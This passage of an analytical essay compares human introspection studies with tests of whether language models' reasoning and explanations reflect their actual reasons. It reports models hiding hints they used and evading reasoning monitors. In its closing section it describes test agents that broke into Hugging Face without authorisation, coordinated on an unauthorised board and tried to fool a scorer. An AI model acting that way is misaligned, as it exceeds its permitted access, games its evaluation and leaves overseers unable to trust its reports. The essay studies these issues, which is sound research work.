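At each sentence of its reasoning, a model can choose which fact to mention and whether to question a step. Suppose that a hint raises the chance of a sentence favouring C from 5% to 10%. No single sentence would look strange, but over thirty sentences the reasoning could drift to C. Researchers tested this with a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They took reasoning that had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, copied the first part into a version of the question with no hint, and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model ended at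 the wrong answer. Since this version had no hint, the hint's influence must have come through the copied text.

This account also explains why a model might not mention the hint. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and writing "the professor said C" usually doesn't help solve the problem. Mentioning the hint is more useful when it conflicts with what the model has worked out, because the model then has to resolve the disagreement. This would fit a study by Cornish and Rogers, described by Young, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

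A nudged model's explanation is incomplete in the same way as one from a shopper who really did find the last pair of stockings softer. But nudging can't explain every case. In Anthropic's reward experiment, some models argued for the right answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one without justification. In the cosine problem, the model never did the calculation it described.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that a chain of thought is an account of reasoning at all. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, when the words themselves hardly matter. His lab found that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work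 in place of readable steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons as a human would.

If Kambhampati is right, the charge loses much of its evidence, because a text that was never a report of the model's reasons can't be a false report of them. The charge would then have to rely on explanations that models give when asked, as in the addition example, and researchers have tested far fewer of these. His view would equally undermine the use of a chain of thought as proof of what a model wants. But it seems too strong as a general claim, because the copied reasoning in the nudging experiment did affect the answer, and which answer it favoured depended on its content.

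### Models in late 2026

The best-known acknowledgement rates, 25% and 39%, describe models from early 2025 and have been difficult to update. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document of test results published with a model) that the model used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, which made the hint test less informative. In later system cards, Anthropic said it no longer had a workable test of faithfulness because its tests relied on misbehavior that recent models rarely showed.

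That was partly mistaken. A largely automated rerun of the hint test on thirty models found that newer Claude models still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, as the nudging account predicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

The figures for the newest models in that rerun are also uncertain because outside researchers have to work from summaries of the models' reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, researchers can't tell whether the raw chain of thought did.

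Developers can read the full chain of thought, and they increasingly ask whether someone reading it could tell if the model was doing something it shouldn't, a property they call monitorability. An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for this, much as an incomplete explanation can still help someone predict what a model will do.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. In its safety overview of Astra from the same month, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to, and calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Neither finding is an acknowledgement rate. The decrease doesn't show that Astra's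 explanations are more often false, since monitorability can also fall because a chain of thought leaves more out.

Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that several safety experts worry other companies will copy and extend. They are less concerned about Astra than about later models whose reasoning people could not read at all. Researchers running the hint test on such models would have no chain of thought to examine and would have to ask the models for their reasons afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson asked the shoppers.

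## One test for both: stated and actual weights in a choice

In the experiments so far, people noticed 13% of the swapped faces at the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints it used. These percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether the model knows itself better than people do.

The 13% figure is how often people noticed that the face they chose had been swapped, while the 25% figure is how often a model mentioned a hint it had used. A woman with a perfect memory for faces would catch every swap even if she had no idea why she preferred the faces she chose. The stocking shoppers would have scored zero on a hint test, because none of them mentioned that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice.

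The scoring differs too. The face experiment counted any sign of noticing, whereas Anthropic looked for the hint in the chain of thought. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that tests like Anthropic's measure what models volunteer about the influences on them, which may be less than they could report if asked. Each figure also varies so much within its own method that one could choose a pair of numbers to favour either side.

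A fair comparison of people and language models needs the same task, the same kind of error and the same scoring. Psychologists have long used a method that nearly meets these requirements, and researchers have recently begun to use it on models.

### How the method works

1. The experimenter offers many pairs of options, such as flats to rent, which differ on the same few attributes.
2. The experimenter estimates from the choices how much each attribute counted.
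3. The experimenter asks the chooser how much each attribute counted.
4. The experimenter correlates the two sets of weights.

Step 2 usually assumes that the chooser adds up the advantages of each option, giving more weight to some than to others. If dᵢ is the difference between options A and B on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, then

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)).

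The experimenter first puts all the attributes on a common scale, so that square metres and decibels are comparable. The chance of picking A is 50% when the weighted differences cancel out, and it rises the more they favour A. A statistical procedure called logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose a woman has made 100 choices between flats, and the results look like this. The numbers are invented.

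| Attribute | Weight estimated from her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 90 | 90 |
| Daylight | 70 | 70 |
| Quiet | 50 | 50 |
| Kitchen | 30 | 30 |
| View | 10 | 50 |

She is right about everything except the view, which mattered much less than she thinks. The correlation between the two columns is 0.83. If she had given the view a weight of 90, the correlation would have been only 0.24. With just five attributes, one large error can lower the correlation a lot, so researchers look at results from many choosers. The correlation also isn't affected by overall scale, so she would get a perfect 1 if she reported half of every true weight.

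Her mistake about the view is a reason error. It does not affect the first column, which comes only from her choices, so we could use that column to predict her next choice even if she had refused to answer any questions.

The method can miss hidden influences because it covers only the listed attributes. If she also tended to pick whichever flat was on the right, she could report all five weights perfectly and still be unaware of that tendency.

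### People choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this method on samples chosen to match the US population in age, race and gender. In two studies, participants made 100 choices between homes, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not tell them they would have to report it.

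People don't always weigh every attribute of their options. Some look at only one, and others count which option is better on more attributes. Morris and colleagues therefore worked out which of several methods best fitted each person's choices. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which could have made accurate self-reports look wrong.

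Morris and colleagues recruited observers to find out whether participants knew more than an outsider could. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, then estimated that person's weights and earned more money for better estimates. The table gives the average correlation between reported and estimated weights.

| Study | People analysed | All choosers | Choosers who used more than one attribute | Observers |
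|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | – |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The choosers were more accurate than the observers, even though nobody paid the choosers for accuracy. They were also far more accurate than experts expected. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Participants knew less about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% by chance.

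The observers' results suggest that people explain themselves using more than the shared beliefs Nisbett and Wilson proposed and observation of their own behaviour. But a chooser has other private information, and may, for example, remember turning down small flats in the past and infer that size mattered this time. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences could explain the whole advantage, but they think this is unlikely, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

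For deliberate choices, these results weaken the parity argument's first premise, that people often misstate the causes of their behaviour. They don't overturn the stocking study, because these participants had the attributes listed in a table in front of them and were told to watch how they chose. Individual accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People may do worse when nobody lists the attributes for them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined people's judgements of AI responses and found that their stated reasons reflected how they perceived a response more than its measured features. Someone who says she values short answers might favour the ones that feel short, whatever their length.

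### Models with invented preferences

A model could do well on this test by guessing. Its report that size matters a lot when choosing a flat may be right simply because it chooses as most people would and can describe what most people want. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 characters, each making a different type of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the options, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed which option the character preferred but didn't include the weights.

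Both models learned the preferences well. The weights estimated from their new choices for the characters correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

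| What the models reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, asked of the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had trained | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights, so the trained models were not just guessing. The researchers had the models practice by giving them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. Practice also helped with 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had to rely on their own assumptions. But the models could have got some of these characters' weights right by common sense.

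Plunkett and colleagues compare the models' scores after practice with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Plunkett and colleagues calculated one correlation over all 500 attributes, whereas the human figure is an average of each person's own correlation. Someone whose reported weights are all half as large as they should be still scores 1 on her own, but her answers can lower a pooled correlation. Many of the people choosing homes also had an easy task, because they had used only one attribute and just had to name it.

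The practice gave the models another advantage, since nobody showed the human participants their true weights for some choices before testing them on others. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests testing whether people report their weights more accurately after training to attend to their own mental processes.

### Preferences that the experimenters put there

The main mismatch is that people came to the experiment with their own preferences, while the researchers had trained most of the models' preferences into them. Those preferences also belonged to characters, so a model that reports how it weighs ceiling height on Macbeth's behalf is less clearly explaining itself than a woman who says why she wanted a flat.

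Training might also have separately taught the models to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. The description would then be accurate without depending on whatever produces the model's choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They compare it to a person who has read that people often rely on a certain mental shortcut and correctly guesses that she is using it, without noticing herself do so. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), it is still an open question whether training had this effect on the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained.

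*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of two smaller models became negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers don't know why.

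They then tuned the training of the largest model and tested it at two points. This time they calculated a separate correlation for each character, as Morris and colleagues did for each person.

| Training step | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights estimated from choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 3,000, the model's reports were about as accurate as people's reports on homes. At step 1,000 its reports were poor, although its choices already followed the intended weights closely. The only large change between the two steps was in how well the model described its choices. This is a problem for the charge, because if the choices at step 3,000 give some ground for saying what the model is trying to get for Macbeth, it is hard to explain why very similar choices at step 1,000 give none.

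To see whether the accurate reports came from the same source as the choices, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. They measured how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In another experiment, they trained only the earlier layers of a medium-sized model. This forced the model to store the preferences there and made its reports markedly more accurate.

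This is some evidence that the accurate models were not just reciting a separately learned description. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a particular model's score can't show whether its reports draw on what drives its choices.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) avoided the problem of trained preferences by testing priorities that models already had. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. The models also had to name the attribute that had mattered most.

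Weights estimated from earlier choices predicted 80.4% of the models' new choices. The models named the attribute with the largest estimated weight only 61% of the time, though they almost never named an irrelevant one such as packaging symmetry. Matching the top attribute is a stricter test than a correlation, because naming safety instead of efficacy is a complete miss even if the two counted almost equally. Some of the mismatches may also come from errors in the estimated weights, which failed to predict about a fifth of the choices.

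### Whether explanations help someone predict a model

Most explanations don't list weights. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that works with ordinary prose. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will say about a similar case.

They had a model judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a patient who differed in at most two respects. They made one prediction knowing only the first answer and another after also reading the explanation. The researchers expressed the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

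gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gain is zero if the explanations didn't help and negative if they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, which also covered income, diabetes and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with adjusted gains from 11% to 36.5%. Before the adjustment, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was more capable. Like the choosers in the human studies, the models seem to have had some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacked.

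Some explanations made predictions worse. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading when it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This was true of 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen 3 model and 12.9% from the smallest Gemma 3 model, but only about 7% from frontier models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

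If the change was not random, the sex of the victims mattered and the explanation left that out. Each model answered each question only once, so an honest explanation could sometimes look misleading if the model wavered between answers. Bias was not usually the problem. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the new case differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex or race had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting their reasoning into words and were not trying to hide prejudice.

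These results suggest that models' explanations aren't worthless, but they don't show how models compare with people, because Mayne and colleagues did not test any people. Researchers could run the same test on people by having them judge the patients and explain their answers.

### The missing hint test

None of these studies gives people and models the same hint test. Showing that models misstate the causes of their behaviour far more often than people do would require such a test, because the stocking study and the hint test for models used different questions and different hidden causes.

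For part of the design, experimenters could follow a suggestion from Morris and colleagues and add a subtle visual cue, which can change how people weigh attributes, then ask participants how it affected their choices. A hint could play the same role for both people and models, and researchers could estimate its weight like that of any other attribute.

Suppose people and models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, which are hard enough that both are often unsure. The experimenter picks one option for each question in advance, then adds a note to 50 randomly chosen questions saying that a professor favours the picked option. If a participant chooses the picked option on 24 of the questions with a note and 10 of those without, the note probably changed about 14 answers. Participants answer each question only once, because repeating questions would not work with people who remember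 their first answer.

Participants would think aloud or write out their reasoning as they worked. Afterwards, the experimenter would ask why they gave certain answers and then how much the notes had influenced them. This would separate what participants volunteer from what they can report when asked about the notes. All participants should have the same access to the questions and notes while explaining their answers. Raters should use the same rule for what counts as acknowledging the hint, and they should not know whether a person or a model wrote each explanation.

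The test should also include hints that have no effect, like the twirling weight in Maier's experiment. Without them, a participant who said every hint had influenced them would get a perfect score. Morris and Plunkett note that causal bypassing can affect hint tests too, since a model may mention a hint only because it is in the text. Observers who saw the questions, notes and answers could also estimate how much the notes had mattered to each participant, much as the observers did for the choices of homes and films.

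## Finding evidence of goals that does not depend on self-explanation

Even a fair hint test would measure only how well people and models explain their answers. To judge whether they were trying to answer correctly, we would have to look at what they did. If we ignored everything a person says about why she acts, we would still have plenty of reasons to think she has goals.

### Five signs in behaviour

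Take the woman hurrying towards the station with a suitcase. An observer who never speaks to her could look for five things:

- She persists past obstacles. When her bus doesn't come, she doesn't go home.
- She switches means. She starts walking, and when it begins to rain she looks for a taxi.
- She is sensitive to cost. She won't pay for the taxi if she has an hour to spare, but she will if she has ten minutes.
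- She stops when she reaches the goal. Once she is in her seat, she no longer hurries.
- The observer can predict what she will do in a new situation. If the train moves to platform 9, she will go to platform 9, although nothing she did before had anything to do with that platform.

Any one of these signs alone is weak evidence of a goal, since water keeps running downhill and a thermostat stops heating when the room is warm. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If you put a card between the filings and the magnet, they press against it forever, whereas Romeo finds a way over the wall to Juliet. The evidence that the woman has a goal is strong because a single hypothesis, that she wants to catch the train, explains all five signs.

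People can show these signs while explaining themselves badly. The participants in Maier's experiment kept working on the two cords after they got stuck and took up a new method within a minute of seeing a cord swing. They were wrong about where the idea came from, but we can see what they were trying to do without their account.

The face experiment offers much less evidence of this kind. Pointing at a photograph takes a second and involves no obstacles, so it reveals little about a participant's goals beyond a willingness to do what the experimenter asked. We are sure the participants had goals mostly because of what we know about the rest of their lives.

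### What it takes to have a goal

The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what the system should believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act to get what it wants. For example, a chess computer's moves are far easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, we are justified in saying that the system has beliefs and desires.

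Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply this idea to models in *Large Language Models* (2023). They would ask when it is reasonable to describe a model as understanding or intending something, rather than whether it "really" does.

On this account, false self-explanations matter only as far as they make a system harder to predict, and they may not make it harder at all. An observer who knows that shoppers like to give sensible reasons can predict that they will mention softness, and also which stockings they will take.

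Dispositional accounts say that wanting something means being inclined to act, feel and think in certain ways. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) set out a version based on the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's work, in which a system has desires if it shows enough of eight tendencies. Someone who wants something typically does what she believes will bring it about, is pleased when it seems to have happened, thinks it good, and notices information relevant to it. Explaining one's actions correctly is not one of the eight, so the shoppers could have had all of them and still been wrong about why they chose the last pair.

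Representational accounts also require an internal state that stands for the goal and helps to cause the behaviour that would achieve it. A system can meet this requirement too and still explain itself falsely. When P.S. pointed to the shovel, information about the snow was guiding his left hand, though the part of his brain that produced speech had no access to it. But unreliable self-explanations are a bigger problem for these accounts than for the others. We can't easily look for such a state in a person's brain, so if we can't trust what the person says, we lose one of the usual ways of finding out what the state represents.

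So none of the three accounts supports the disqualification premise. (Some philosophers do think that the reasons people state help to create their goals, and for them a false reason would matter more.)

### Mistaken choices and changed minds

A shopper who defends a jam that was swapped for the one she chose seems not to know what she wants. That would count against her having goals more directly than a bad explanation does, but whether it is true depends on what happened in her mind after the swap.

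On the usual interpretation, she has made a choice error. She still prefers the grapefruit jam and is wrong to think she picked the cinnamon-apple. But she may have changed her mind instead. Once she believes she chose cinnamon-apple, she may come to prefer it, and the reasons she gives may be her real reasons for a preference she formed less than a minute ago. The philosopher Dominic Lopes proposed in 2014 that this happens in the face experiment.

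Some evidence suggests that defending a choice one did not make can shift later preferences. When the Lund researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had accepted a swap tended to choose the face they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues reported a similar effect on political opinions in 2018. Participants failed to correct about half of the altered answers, and a week later their opinions had moved towards the answers they had accepted. The change was much larger among people who had given reasons for the altered answer than among those who had only acknowledged it.

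If these people changed their minds, they were right about what they wanted when they spoke. They didn't know that they had wanted the opposite a moment earlier, or why they had switched. They were still wrong about the past whenever they said "I chose her because...". The repeated choices don't establish whether they changed their minds, because someone who remembers defending a face may pick it again just to be consistent.

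This interpretation credits people with more self-knowledge, but it suggests that their goals are less stable, since a preference can reverse when someone misreports it. The opinions of Strandberg's participants were still stable enough for ordinary prediction, because they held steady until someone interfered with them. On the statements that nobody had altered, participants gave much the same answers throughout.

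Asking people for reasons can also make their statements a worse guide to their behaviour. In a 1984 study, Wilson and colleagues asked people to assess their romantic relationships and predict how the relationships would turn out. Those who did not have to give reasons first made better predictions. An observer who wants to know whether a couple will stay together might therefore learn more from how they spend their weekends than from the reasons they give.

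### Accepting the conclusion for people

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*. He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and desires for introspection to report. The brain improvises each thought as it is needed, along with the reasons for it. Chater cites choice blindness as part of his evidence. He also uses the example of Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. There is no fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote, because she is fictional. Chater thinks that a real woman who survived such an attempt would also be inventing her motives if she tried to explain it.

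Chater's view comes close to answering the parity argument by denying that either people or models have goals. But he thinks people tend to follow their own precedents rather than behave at random, because the brain builds each new thought out of earlier ones.

That concession leaves room for an objection. Someone training to be a doctor who follows her precedents closely enough will keep at it for years, find another way to pay when her grant runs out, and turn down a job that would make her quit. On Dennett's account or a dispositional one, she has the goal of becoming a doctor, whether or not her brain stores a motive with that content. Chater's argument counts against hidden motives that are there to be discovered, but we can reject those and still hold that people have goals.

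Critics can also say that the evidence is too narrow to support the conclusion. Choosing between strangers' faces is very different from deciding to have a child, and the children who chose between familiar chocolates caught most of the swaps. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people who chose between homes described their own priorities better than observers who had seen all their choices, which is surprising if the choosers were making up their reasons on the spot. Chater could answer that they improvised a rule early on and then remembered it. That would explain the result, but a rule that someone remembers and follows for the next ninety choices is already quite like a stable preference.

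### The same signs in models

We can look for the same signs in a model, as long as it has a task other than describing itself. Successful prediction is the easiest to test. The forecasts in the *Trilemma* study and Freedman and Toni's predictions of models' choices are both good evidence of stable patterns, but the new cases were very similar to the old ones. Neither study changed the situation so that the same goal would require different behavior, as moving the train to another platform does for a passenger.

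In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They first measured what a model could do on separate parts of a task, then estimated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. If it measures carefully when that is the whole task, but carelessly when it also has to build, it is not doing all it can to build a tall tower.

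Most of the models fell short of their estimated best, though each was fairly consistent across tasks. Encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. This suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees and is separate from ability. But a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean a lack of effort, because combining several skills may be harder than using each one alone, and the estimate can leave out that difficulty.

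Other tests examine whether a model's preferences are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tried to give each outcome a score so that the model always preferred the outcome with the higher score. This is impossible if the preferences go in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models' answers fitted such scores better and contained fewer circles.

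Consistent answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence of goals than they may seem. A model that says which outcome it prefers is describing itself, so the test relies on the kind of evidence we are trying to avoid. A model could also have learned a consistent ranking from what people write about good and bad outcomes, without being inclined to bring about any of them. And because the model has to choose, it will appear to have a preference even when it has none.

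Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025) that compared models' words with their actions. The researchers asked models for their views, for instance on whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had them act on a related matter, such as choosing between disposable and reusable cutlery. Afterwards, the models debated the issue, faced attempts to persuade them, or read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views had changed significantly, and their actions had changed to match.

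The models therefore failed one test of consistency, because their views shifted during the conversation, but did fairly well on another, because their actions still tended to follow what they said. Friedman and Duede add that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs. The same applies to goals, since a model could adjust both its answers and its actions to fit the text it is given. But Strandberg's participants show that a change of opinion under outside influence doesn't prove there was no opinion to begin with.

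Sometimes a model shows signs of a goal in one setting but not in another. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. She probably memorised the answers. A model that pursues a goal only when the instructions are worded a particular way would deserve the same suspicion. For this reason, Van Dijk and colleagues recommend rewording test questions and repeating them.

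But a failure counts against a capacity only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models used to have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to models receiving text in chunks that can be longer than a single letter. That is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Similarly, an agent that gives up on a task may have run out of time or lacked a tool it needed. We could conclude that it had no goal only if we saw it give up when nothing was stopping it.

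### Why looking inside is not enough

Researchers can inspect every number that a model computes, which nobody can do with a person. Goldstein and Levinstein see this access as an advantage for representational accounts, because we have comparatively little evidence from a model's behaviour. If we could find the goal inside the model, it seems we could ignore both what the model says and what it does.

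Friedman and Duede think this is a mistake. Research of this kind usually starts with a list of what a belief, desire or intention is supposed to do, then searches the model for a state that does those things. They argue that this search alone can't rule out other states that would look much the same inside the model.

Friedman and Duede's main example concerns belief. A lawyer may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything around it, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with what else she says in court, just as a belief would. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she does elsewhere, such as whether she would leave him alone with her savings. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small program trained to use a model's internal activity to classify the statement the model is processing as true or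 false. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could distinguish a belief from something the model merely accepts in the current context.

Goals raise the same problem. A model might contain a state that represents finishing the task and helps cause its next action, but that state might disappear as soon as the instructions change. Examining only one run would not reveal this dependence on the instructions.

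Friedman and Duede also discuss a study by Williams of whether models have anything like intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find internal activity corresponding to the final word before the model writes it. Williams noticed that a rejected rhyme, such as "cat" when the model had settled on "hat", continued to influence the line. He took this to conflict with the idea that an intention is a commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people keep alternatives open too. Someone who plans to drive to work may still choose a house near a bus stop in case the car breaks down. To tell whether the second rhyme is a sign of weak commitment or of a sensible fallback, a researcher would have to make the model's first plan fail and observe what it does next.

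Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We have to know that birds fly before we can ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede propose varying a model's training, instructions, prompt, available tools and earlier conversation to see how its behaviour changes. The tests should be severe, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false.

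Many tests of goals are not severe in this sense. For example, the models that Anthropic rewarded for following hints could have passed such a test from habit alone. In a severe test, researchers would reward the models for avoiding hints, tell them so, and check whether their answers changed straight away.

Behavioural evidence also has limits. Friedman and Duede admit that a result in one setting may not hold in another, and welcome the slower progress this implies. Two systems can also behave alike for different reasons, as Gupta and colleagues' list of possible causes shows, and intervening inside a model may then help to tell those reasons apart. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers need to know what a model does across different situations before they can say what an internal state is for, but they don't reject such interventions.

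### The motive of OpenAI's agents

Researchers faced these problems outside the laboratory after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, in July 2026. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the agents' test was scored. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions.

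The test asks an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them began sharing ideas on an unauthorised message board. Within hours they had a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents had based their belief on a published description of the test, so it was not confabulation.

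The conclusion about motive comes largely from the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons they gave, with more than one label allowed per agent. The labels included information about the scorer or access to it for 97 agents, and solutions or records of other attempts for 89. At least 86 agents had both labels, so these counts can't show which motive mattered more. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

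There are two reasons to discount this evidence. First, a chain of thought can leave out or misstate what produced an action. Second, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the chains of thought, and that model had itself taken part in the incident, although Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the full report puts its share of the activity at only about 5%. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said it was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

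Now suppose we ignore the written reasoning altogether and go through the five signs.

The agents persisted for days and switched between three different ways of making an illegitimate flag look legitimate: altering the target program, altering the record of what they had done, and interfering with the scoring. It is hard to think of another purpose that all three would serve. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, most of them for this work. Although the assignments are text, they aren't self-explanations, because they tell others what to do.

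The agents also took risks and sacrifices into account. Some risked or gave up their chance of completing their own task to find out how the scorer worked. Recruiters for these experiments often looked for agents with little budget left, because they had less to lose. After one agent's run ended for good during a risky experiment, the others warned each other not to repeat it and became much more careful.

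Stopping is less informative about the agents' goals. If the agents had wanted only correct flags, they could have submitted them and finished. Many kept working, which suggests they wanted something more, such as a flag the scorer would accept. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, perhaps partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. But the drop may also have occurred because many runs ended at about the same time, including those of every attack coordinator the researchers had identified. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, so nobody could observe whether they would have stopped after finding one.

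The researchers also could not test predictions in new situations, because the model behind most of the attack was no longer available to them or even to OpenAI's own researchers. With access to it, they could have truthfully told some agents that nobody would check how they got the flag. Agents that were trying to fool the scorer should then have submitted their flags and lost interest in the scorer.

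Without the written reasoning, there is still a good case that many of the agents were trying to get passing scores by deceiving the scorer. The case for the narrower claim, that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, is much weaker. An agent that already has a flag might still want to steal a worked solution to see how to get the flag in the approved way, and it would search the same records as an agent that wanted to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues point out that many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, and so that there was no solution to steal, but we know how confident they were mostly from what they wrote. The split between 60% and 30% has no support without the written reasoning.

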